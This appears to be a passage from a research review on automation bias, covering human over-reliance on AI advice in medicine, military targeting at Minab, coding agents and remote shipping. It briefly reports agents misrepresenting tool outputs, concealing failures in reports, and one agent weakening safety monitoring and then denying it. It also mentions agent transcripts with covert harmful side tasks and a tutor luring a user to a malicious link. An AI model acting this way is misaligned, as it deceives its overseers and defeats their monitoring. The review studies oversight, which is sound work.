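| Question split into parts | 35.8% | −7.7 (−19.3 to 3.9) | 20.5% | +1.2 (−6.2 to 8.7) |

Seeing the top two answers raised participants' overall accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Almost all the clear benefit came from questions the AI had answered correctly. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong.

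Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it meets only the looser definition. Accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong did not fall, and may have risen. People working alone had got fewer than a fifth of those questions right, so accuracy had little room to fall. People using the AI also saw two suggestions, so the right answer could be on the screen even when the AI's main answer was wrong.

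The gains may not differ between the two groups of questions, even though only one group showed a clear gain. If the two estimates are independent, the gains differ by about 12 points, with an interval from roughly −2 to 26, which includes zero. The comparison with people working alone is also harder to interpret, because the researchers let participants search the web and consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI entirely.

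Splitting the questions into smaller tasks avoided the lopsided pattern mainly because it helped in neither group. The researchers suggest that people deferred less because they did not see the AI's answers, but the screen showed its proposed answers to the smaller tasks. The AI also wrote the final answer, so the figures don't measure the person's judgment alone.

The average combines very different results across tasks, although each task had few questions. Splitting seemed to help with questions that required several separate facts, which people could look up one at a time. But on 12 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%, and on the 17 questions about deception, none of the final answers was right.

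The deception failures came from how the AI divided the work. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this conversation into ten tasks about weeds, plants and cats. None of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could do all ten perfectly without looking for deception.

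### Doctors with the scan or record in front of them

Doctors have knowledge that online participants may lack, but a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggested that this knowledge is not enough to catch an AI's mistakes, even when doctors have the original image. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

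The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience only partly protected them from wrong suggestions, even though everyone had the same images to look at.

These falls in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with no suggestion. For example, a radiologist who would rate 60% of the images correctly alone might rate 80% correctly with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. The measured fall would be 60 points, although the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by only 40. The researchers also made up the suggestions, so the 30% error rate was not that of any real product.

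Jabbour and colleagues compared doctors' accuracy with and without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy from the unassisted level to 61.7%. Also showing doctors the model's explanations raised it to 63.9%, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

Language models can also argue for a diagnosis in fluent prose. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use and limits of AI. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half received its ordinary advice. For the other half, the advice on three of the six cases contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted and that a trained doctor should have been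 able to identify.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 22 doctors with sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the 22 with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also lowered the accuracy of doctors' first-choice diagnoses by 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

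Those averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the advice may have been larger.

This was not a full test of over-reliance either, since no group worked without ChatGPT. The results also don't measure the average effect of using a chatbot in a clinic. If only 5% of its answers contained such errors, a loss of 28 points on those answers would lower average accuracy by 1.4 points, and a gain of about 1.5 points on the other 95% would offset that.

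In a 2026 follow-up to this trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six cases again contained planted errors. The trial tested whether ratings of the advice's reliability would help, and they raised scores by 7.6 points. Because both groups received the planted errors, the trial cannot show how much harm the errors did.

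*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which an AI suggested diagnoses while doctors interviewed simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). When the researchers hid the wrong suggestion, doctors still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Most of the agreement with the AI's mistakes would therefore probably have happened without its advice, which is why an unassisted group matters. The remaining difference of 16 percentage points could be due to chance.

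*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found clearer harm in a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanations. The students were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so their confidence gave them no warning that the AI had misled them.

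Expertise seems to reduce both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that more advanced training in breast imaging appeared to strongly protect residents against wrong estimates, but the experiment involved only 20 residents, who read written descriptions instead of images.

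People who doubt an AI can still accept its mistakes. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The same article describes an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes what is probably the same experiment and reports that wrong advice still lowered accuracy below the unassisted level.

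### When following the AI is the better policy

One reply to these experiments is that people should often follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, even though it will sometimes mislead them. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* supports this view. Doctors made 1,300 assessments of ear images and could revise each diagnosis after seeing an AI's recommendation. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points.

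Only 13 of those 46 cases involved deference. In these, the doctor had disagreed with a wrong recommendation and then abandoned the right diagnosis. In the remaining 33, the doctor and the AI had initially agreed on the right answer. Doctors kept a right diagnosis against the AI's advice in at most 33 other cases, so they gave way in at least 28% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. But when they rejected the AI's recommendation, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time, so more resistance would probably have made them less accurate overall.

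Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the possibility that doctors will make a better AI less accurate. In the invented example at the start, the AI is right on 225 questions that people working alone get wrong, and wrong on 60 that they get right. If each question has only two possible answers, the AI is right in 225 of their 285 disagreements, or 79%. Someone who cannot tell which disagreements the AI gets wrong should therefore follow it every time.

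That policy fails when people can identify cases in which the AI is unusually weak. On the 280 difficult sentences in the fact-checking study, the AI was right only about 42% of the time when it disagreed with a person working alone. Following it on those sentences would have been a mistake, even though it was more accurate than people on the whole collection.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure if the AI's errors do more harm than other mistakes. Failing to catch a cancer the AI missed, for example, may be much worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. In the invented example, the AI alone makes 100 errors. People working alone are wrong in 40 of those cases and in 225 of the cases the AI gets right. People who see the AI's answers are wrong in 70 and 108 respectively.

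Suppose each uncorrected AI error does $k$ times as much harm as any other mistake. The total harm is then $225+40k$ for people alone, $108+70k$ for people with AI assistance and $100k$ for the AI alone. The AI alone does the least harm if $k$ is below 3.6, and people alone do the least if $k$ is above 3.9. People with AI assistance do the least harm only in the narrow range between. Adding a human checker can therefore be a poor compromise if the checker defers too much to catch serious errors and still makes mistakes that the AI would not have made.

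In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to judging medical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance or performance on the AI's own task, because these measures can fail to show when it is useful to clinicians. For example, a suggestion that leaves the diagnosis unchanged might still help a doctor decide what to examine next. This is a good reason not to reject a system because of the split test alone, but it doesn't help a hospital that is counting on its doctors to catch the system's errors.

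An AI's past accuracy is also a poor guide after something changes, such as the scanner or the mix of patients. Someone who always follows the AI will not notice if it becomes less accurate. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that doctors had trouble learning from feedback that contradicted an AI. The AI had wrongly classified fictitious patients as either very sensitive or insensitive to a medicine. The doctors treated these patients and saw outcomes showing that all of them were equally sensitive.

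Following the AI when it is confident and checking its other answers, as in the fact-checking study, is a sensible compromise only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the three sets of questions about deception that Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. One set consisted of records of AI agents that were doing an ordinary job and might also have been secretly carrying out a harmful task. GPT-5-mini misjudged about 40% of these records while remaining highly confident, so people who checked only its uncertain answers would have missed most of those mistakes.

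## People who supervise AI systems whose inputs they cannot see

The people in those experiments could usually examine the evidence themselves, such as a scan, a patient's record or a web page. Many people who supervise AI systems see only what the system passes on. An officer approving a target may see a label on a map, a programmer may see a summary written by the program that did the work, and someone steering a ship from shore sees whatever its cameras and receivers send. The accidents suggest asking what such supervisors see, where the information came from, how old it is, and whether they can check it against a source that would not be wrong for the same reason.

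### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The figures in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) add up to 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and its military has investigated but published nothing. Almost everything known about how the school became a target therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

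Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarizes the press accounts as describing outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. This summary is not separate evidence. Much of the detail comes from CNN and from Bloomberg, whose investigation appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other outlets repeated their reporting. For example, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites Bloomberg, and SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites CNN. Bloomberg and CNN may also have spoken to some of the same people.

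The evidence for outdated intelligence is the strongest because satellite images support it independently of what officials said. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes what happened inside the intelligence agencies.

| Date | Evidence about the site | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the school building and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound | The targeting database listed the site as a military facility |
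| 2016–2017 | Images show a barrier between the two and a separate entrance to the school | The listing did not change |
| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings | The listing did not change |
| 2019 | An American analyst noted changes at the site in an intelligence tool | The tool had no connection to the targeting database |
| After 2019 | Analysts reviewed the building several more times | Nobody updated the database |
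| December 2025 | Images show dozens of people, apparently playing in the yard | It is unclear whether anyone choosing targets looked at them |

The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. As the war approached, analysts hurried to update thousands of records. They began with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order makes some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a fixed building's use can also change. The record for Minab was outdated advice, because it still listed the school as a military facility years after a barrier had separated it from the base.

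Reports differ on how old the targeting information was. The New York Times found that targeting staff were using images that nobody had updated for seven years, while CNN's sources said the information was more than ten years old. The difference matters because an image from 2019 would have shown the barrier and the separate entrance. If staff had such an image, they had the evidence but did not question the label attached to it.

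### Two accounts of the warnings

According to CNN's sources, whose account is relayed in Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, the military's system for building target lists showed warnings that records were years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve any such target before it could go on the list. Senior commanders approved such targets anyway, and two of the three sources said the commanders did so to save time.

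Bloomberg's sources said that some people at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs in one display. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. It is unclear why some staff thought it would also catch old data.

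If Maven had no such function, they could infer nothing from the lack of a warning. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets have badly outdated records. A program that flags nine out of ten of these leaves five unflagged. A program that never checks the age of a record leaves all 50 unflagged, and an unflagged target looks the same on screen with either program.

These accounts describe different mistakes. A commander who saw a warning and overrode it gave a computer's advice too little weight. Someone who saw no warning, and assumed that Maven would have raised one, made an omission error. Both could have happened with the same target if one system passed it to the next without the warnings, but nobody has established this publicly.

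Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence that the software was to blame. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract. According to another person, Palantir added functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven had not done this before, or had done it less well. The new functions are not evidence that Maven malfunctioned, because a program that isn't designed to check its data can display a school as a naval base while working as intended.

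The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is also uncertain. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets within Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude helped choose this site.

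Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* bases its conclusion on its own sources and notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. This reasonably defends the reviewers, whose sensing was impaired. But blaming people doesn't rule out over-reliance on AI, since people also decided how far to trust the program.

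### Checks within reach, and what officials have published

The planners had access to better independent evidence than the crew of Flight 603. The school had a website and was active on social media, and anyone could buy satellite images of its soccer pitch. Central Command's civilian protection team might have looked for such signs, but the Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and it did not review the location. Such reviews were customary but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have prompted a warning.

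Commanders can also order target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". Officials could still have missed the school during vetting if they used images from before 2016 and never saw the 2019 remark.

Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. At Minab, the age of the record would have been a good reason to do so, but rechecking every old record would have taken time that commanders were reportedly unwilling to spend.

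By late November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released the findings that investigators gave Central Command in April. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to wait until after the elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline has little force while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

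The delay affects accountability and may also affect later targeting. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One American official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see the interviews with those involved, although the interviews might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets.

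The most substantial public official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, and that it had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. These findings concern a legal duty and do not establish how much Maven, the database or the override of the warnings contributed.

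### Software agents

A programmer who supervises a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code over many steps, can often open every file it has changed, but the amount of material makes it difficult to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that agents generate plans, reasoning and results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Agents also ask for approval so often that users stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

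Supervisors therefore take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experienced developers can also rely too much on an agent when they work slightly outside their expertise, such as in an unfamiliar programming language.

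An agent's plan is a forecast of its own work, and it may be out of date within minutes. If the agent meets an obstacle and changes its approach, a supervisor who still has the original plan in mind is relying on outdated advice.

Passing tests are better evidence because a computer has run the code, but their value depends on who wrote them. Suppose a company wants to send customers a reminder 30 working days after an invoice, and the agent takes this to mean 30 calendar days. If the agent also writes the tests, they will check for 30 calendar days, and the code will pass because it shares the tests' misunderstanding. If someone at the company had written a test from the original request, the code would fail it.

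An agent's summary of its finished work is weak evidence unless the supervisor can check it against another source. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that misrepresent what their tools returned or write reports that conceal failures. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. But this is a position paper, and some of its evidence for lost skills is preliminary. It is easier to believe that supervisors take shortcuts, since shortcuts save time and usually work.

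People who review an agent's work from outside often have even less to go on. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out steps of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the execution records or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. With the code alone, a reviewer can start a new run but cannot tell whether the published result was typical or the best of many attempts. Also, only 38% of the systems had any reported method for checking that a finding was new, though the study's coders agreed less closely on this than on which files were public.

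Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. Only one of them had a validated external check within the loop, and that system predated agents built on language models. External checking is much better in mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, whatever the agent claims. A person then has to check only that the theorem is the one they wanted.

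### When checking is worth the effort

Skipping checks need not involve any bias. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI unchecked. Checking with effort $s$ catches a fraction $\phi(s)$ of the AI's errors, and the worker redoes any task in which they find one. If the AI succeeds with probability $p_a$ and the worker with probability $p_w$, a delegated task succeeds with probability

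$$p_a+(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w .$$

In the paper's main illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 points for a success and loses 6 for a failure, a difference of 14. Handing over the task unchecked lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 points on average. Someone who is poor at checking will therefore do the task by hand if avoiding the effort is worth 1.3 points to them, but give it to the AI unchecked if avoiding it is worth 1.5. This small difference lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%.

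Whether the second worker checks depends on how many errors a check would find. Redoing a failed task is worth 14 × 0.75 − 1.5 = 9 points, and the AI fails 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 3.15 points per task. Suppose a full check deducts 1 point. Catching 60% of the errors would add 1.89 points per task, which makes the check worthwhile, but catching 20% would add only 0.63 points, which is less than the deduction.

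Delegating without checking can benefit the worker but hurt the employer. In the same illustration, turning a failure into a success is worth 26 points to the employer, which bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. When the second worker delegates without checking, the worker gains 0.1 points and the employer loses 2.15.

A better AI can make this conflict harder to resolve. If the AI succeeded 95% of the time, a full check that caught every error would earn the worker only 0.45 points, less than half the points the worker would give up to do it. The employer would still gain about 0.65 points from the check, so the employer would want it done even though the worker had good reason to skip it.

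Huang and colleagues' main model assumes that workers know how reliable they and the AI are, and that they always find more errors when they put in more effort. The second assumption fails when supervisors cannot see the inputs. An officer studying a photograph from 2013 will not find a wall built in 2016, however long they look. In the model, a worker in that position would make no effort to check, because only different evidence could help.

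### Ships controlled from shore

An operator who controls a ship through a data link has even fewer ways to check its instruments than the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who had lookouts but ignored them. The operator's whole view comes from the ship's cameras, radar, satellite receivers and other sensors.

The view also arrives slightly late. At 17 knots, the speed of the *Marco Polo*, a ship covers about 17 meters during a two-second delay, which hardly matters in open water. A frozen picture is more dangerous because the ship will move more than 500 meters if the display stops updating for a minute and nobody notices. By comparison, the *Rosco Poplar* came within 200 meters of its reef.

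How well the operator can check the ship's position depends on what the ship transmits. If the ship sends only a chart with its position marked, one bad receiver can mislead the operator as it misled the *Rosco Poplar*'s crew. If the ship also sends the radar image and water depth, the operator can compare them with the chart and use parallel indexing as easily from shore as from the bridge. A traffic service with its own radar could check the position without relying on the ship's sensors. AIS is not an independent check because it broadcasts the position supplied by the ship.

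Remote operators also lose cues that don't come from instruments. The *Marco Polo* shook for about 20 seconds when it struck the first shoal, and an operator ashore would have felt nothing. But someone ashore is not in danger and may have other sources to consult. On the night of the accident, the rescue operator had a better idea of the ferry's position than its captain did. A remote operator can also often stop the ship while working out what is wrong, although a stopped ship may drift.

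The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, was scheduled to adopt a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code was to be voluntary at first, with a binding version planned to take effect in 2032. The working group preparing it agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but should be able to intervene when necessary. That is a sensible minimum, but a master who is able to intervene may see no reason to if a faulty receiver wrongly shows the ship on its planned track.

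### Advice that comes with reasons

An AI system can give reasons for its output and answer questions about it, so Enbridge's leak-detection analyst is a closer comparison than a failed altimeter or any other instrument that only shows a reading. He had a plausible explanation for each alarm, and his colleagues stopped looking for other explanations.

Questions help when the answers lead to something the supervisor can check. At Minab, it would have been useful to ask which satellite image supported the target's label and how old it was. Asking an AI whether it is sure gives the supervisor little to check, like asking the controller for Flight 603's altitude again. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people followed the AI's wrong verdicts most when they could also read its reasoning.

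Unlike ice in a pitot tube, an AI system's errors may be shaped by the habits of the person supervising it. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor supervision can feed back into that training. If hurried supervisors approve work that merely looks right, training on their approval could produce more work of that kind, and the remaining errors would tend to be ones that supervisors don't notice.

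Comparing AI systems to instruments can also understate what AI can do. A blocked altimeter cannot detect that its air is trapped, but a program that reads a target record could compare the record's date with newer images and report a conflict. Supervisors may reasonably want this help, provided they know whether the program offers it.

### Asking a second model

A supervisor who doubts one AI model can put the same question to another, but the two models may share a fault, as two altimeters on one pressure line can. They may have been trained on much of the same text or receive the same wrong input. If the second model receives only the first one's summary, it cannot find anything the summary left out. Having a model check its own work is an even weaker test. Ding and colleagues describe a chemistry system called ChemCrow, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct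 results from flawed ones when it evaluated itself.

Suppose that several models each classify sites as military or civilian. On 5% of the sites, the record is out of date and misleads every model. On the rest, each model is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. One model alone misclassifies 14.5% of the sites. When two models agree, they are wrong 7.2% of the time, about half as often.

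When ten models all agree, they are wrong about 13% of the time. Because the models make separate mistakes, they are seldom unanimous, but they always agree when a record is outdated. Outdated records therefore make up a larger share of unanimous cases than of all cases, and they account for nearly all the wrong unanimous answers.

Checking a system's output against different evidence can help more than changing the model. The Los Angeles Times describes automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps, and reports that the Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines in June 2026. Such a check would be much cruder than Maven, but an error in the military database would not affect it. If public maps revealed 80% of the changes that the database had missed, the check would reduce the number of outdated targets on a list from 50 to ten.

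A human colleague may also rely on the AI. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, reports on an analysis that a person produced using false claims from an AI model. If an officer had compared that analysis with the model's own answer, the two could easily have agreed, and the officer could not have known that both came from the same source.

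## Measures tested to keep operators checking

Enbridge's operators had accurate pressure records and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a working radar, but neither group made good use of them. Researchers have tested several ways to get people to check such evidence before they accept advice. Nearly all the experiments gave participants a reliable source to check, so the results apply less well to an operator whose only other source has the same fault.

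### Access to the raw data

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 students looked after a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected about six containers of the finished product a minute, showing a red light for those it classified as bad and a green light for those it classified as good. The students decided which containers to send back while also doing mental arithmetic. The system caught 80% of the bad containers but raised false alarms for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were genuine from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were bad, and they told the students this share.

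In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm. A right decision gained as many points as a wrong one lost, so the best policy was to respond to every alarm if more than half were genuine and to none if fewer were. Many students instead responded to some alarms and ignored others. When 30% of the alarms were genuine, five students responded to an average of 47% of all alarms. Because they were guessing, they could expect to be right about 0.47 × 0.3 + 0.53 × 0.7 = 51% of the time, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alarm.

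In the second experiment, students could spend about eight seconds opening an image that always showed the container's true condition, and they hardly ever ignored alarms. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, they checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions were right. But in the groups where at most half the alarms were genuine, students completed about 19% less arithmetic than in the first experiment. Wiczorek and Manzey describe the same trade-off in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, noting that ignoring alarms harms safety but checking all of them reduces productivity.

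Access to the image did less to prevent over-reliance. When 90% of the alarms were genuine, students most often responded without checking, and only 87% of their decisions were right. They therefore made more mistakes with the more reliable alarms. They also seldom checked green lights, which meant there was no alarm. When 98% of green lights were correct, students almost never checked them. When 93% were correct, they checked about 40%, but only about 9% in another experiment that added a third task.

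The third task reduced checking more than a longer check did. Raising the time for a check from 8 to 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly, but with the third task, students again ignored most alarms when only 10% were genuine. A control room that wants its staff to check alarms may therefore gain more by reducing their other work than by making each check a few seconds faster.

All of this depended on the image being right. If it had just repeated the alarm system's output, it would have confirmed every alarm, and when 10% of alarms were genuine, a student who believed it would have been wrong nine times out of ten. The pilot of the *Rosco Poplar* similarly checked the ship's position against a portable unit that was only repeating it.

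### Training with deliberate failures

Telling people that a computer can be wrong has limited effect, as Skitka's experiments showed. Letting them experience a failure seems to work better. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 88 engineering students were trained to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed the faults, and the researchers warned everyone to check its diagnoses against the tank levels and gas flows. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong.

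At the end of the session the aid gave another wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail earlier accepted it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20%). In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed for a check, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking just as thoroughly. Manzey and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found a similar benefit.

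In another experiment in the same paper, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, even though 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students who caught the mistake had slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. In the larger experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked students what they had seen. Three who had followed the wrong diagnosis remembered a normal nitrogen flow, although the display had shown a much lower one. A log showing that an operator opened the right page is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked it.

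The benefit of training also depends on which failure people practise. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same kind of simulation with 23 students. For about half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. When it later missed a fault, 18% of these students overlooked it too, compared with 80% of the rest. By the next missed fault, the gap had almost closed, presumably because the others had learned from the first one. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and the training made no difference.

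These results qualify Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training cannot prevent automation bias. Practice considerably reduced students' errors on the type of failure they had experienced. However, the groups were small, and the sessions lasted hours, while an operator may go years between failures.

The students could always use the tank levels and flows to find out what was true. A pilot in cloud with a doubtful altimeter may have no reliable source to check, and training that teaches distrust could lead that pilot to reject good advice. Training for impaired instruments should also include practice in finding evidence that the fault doesn't affect. An awareness course on satellite interference doesn't give a ship's officer that practice.

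### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people form their own opinion first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people who chose substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. Some had to choose before they saw an AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All three are forms of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but still followed many of them.

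*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Staff who dislike a safeguard and use it hundreds of times a week will look for ways around it.

Later results are mixed. In the *AI Watchdog* (2026) experiment, 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

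A measure might reduce over-reliance only by making people follow all advice less. Suppose an AI is right on 80 questions out of 100 and people accept 90% of its answers, right or wrong. If a measure lowers that to 70% for both kinds, people will accept four fewer wrong answers but also reject 16 more right ones. They will look more careful in a test of over-reliance, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

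Deciding before receiving advice may even backfire when the advice comes from the same source as the operator's own reading. If the captain of F-HJAV had formally committed to 18,000 feet before asking the controller, he would have relied on the faulty air data computer. The controller's matching figure might then have reassured him even more, because he had already reached his own answer. Deciding first is more useful when the advice is independent, because it keeps the operator's estimate separate and any disagreement visible.

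### Making answers easier to check

People may skip checks because checking is as much work as doing the task themselves. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 using mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the way out. Some explanations let people check the suggestion by following a route to see whether it crossed a wall. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone, according to *AI Watchdog*.

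A maze is an unusually favorable case because the evidence needed to check the answer is already on the screen. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely improve joint decisions because most don't let people verify the answer. For example, an explanation of why a scan suggests cancer may describe the program's reasoning clearly without helping a doctor tell whether the patient has cancer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* similarly concludes that making answers easier to verify requires suitable information from outside the model.

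Recent experiments suggest that evidence helps people catch a model's errors better than the model's explanations do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a language model. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation visibly contradicted itself. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both helped people assess answers faster without lowering their overall accuracy, but people who received the explanations were worse at detecting the AI's errors. This agrees with the findings of Jain and colleagues, whose raters did best with quoted evidence and no verdict.

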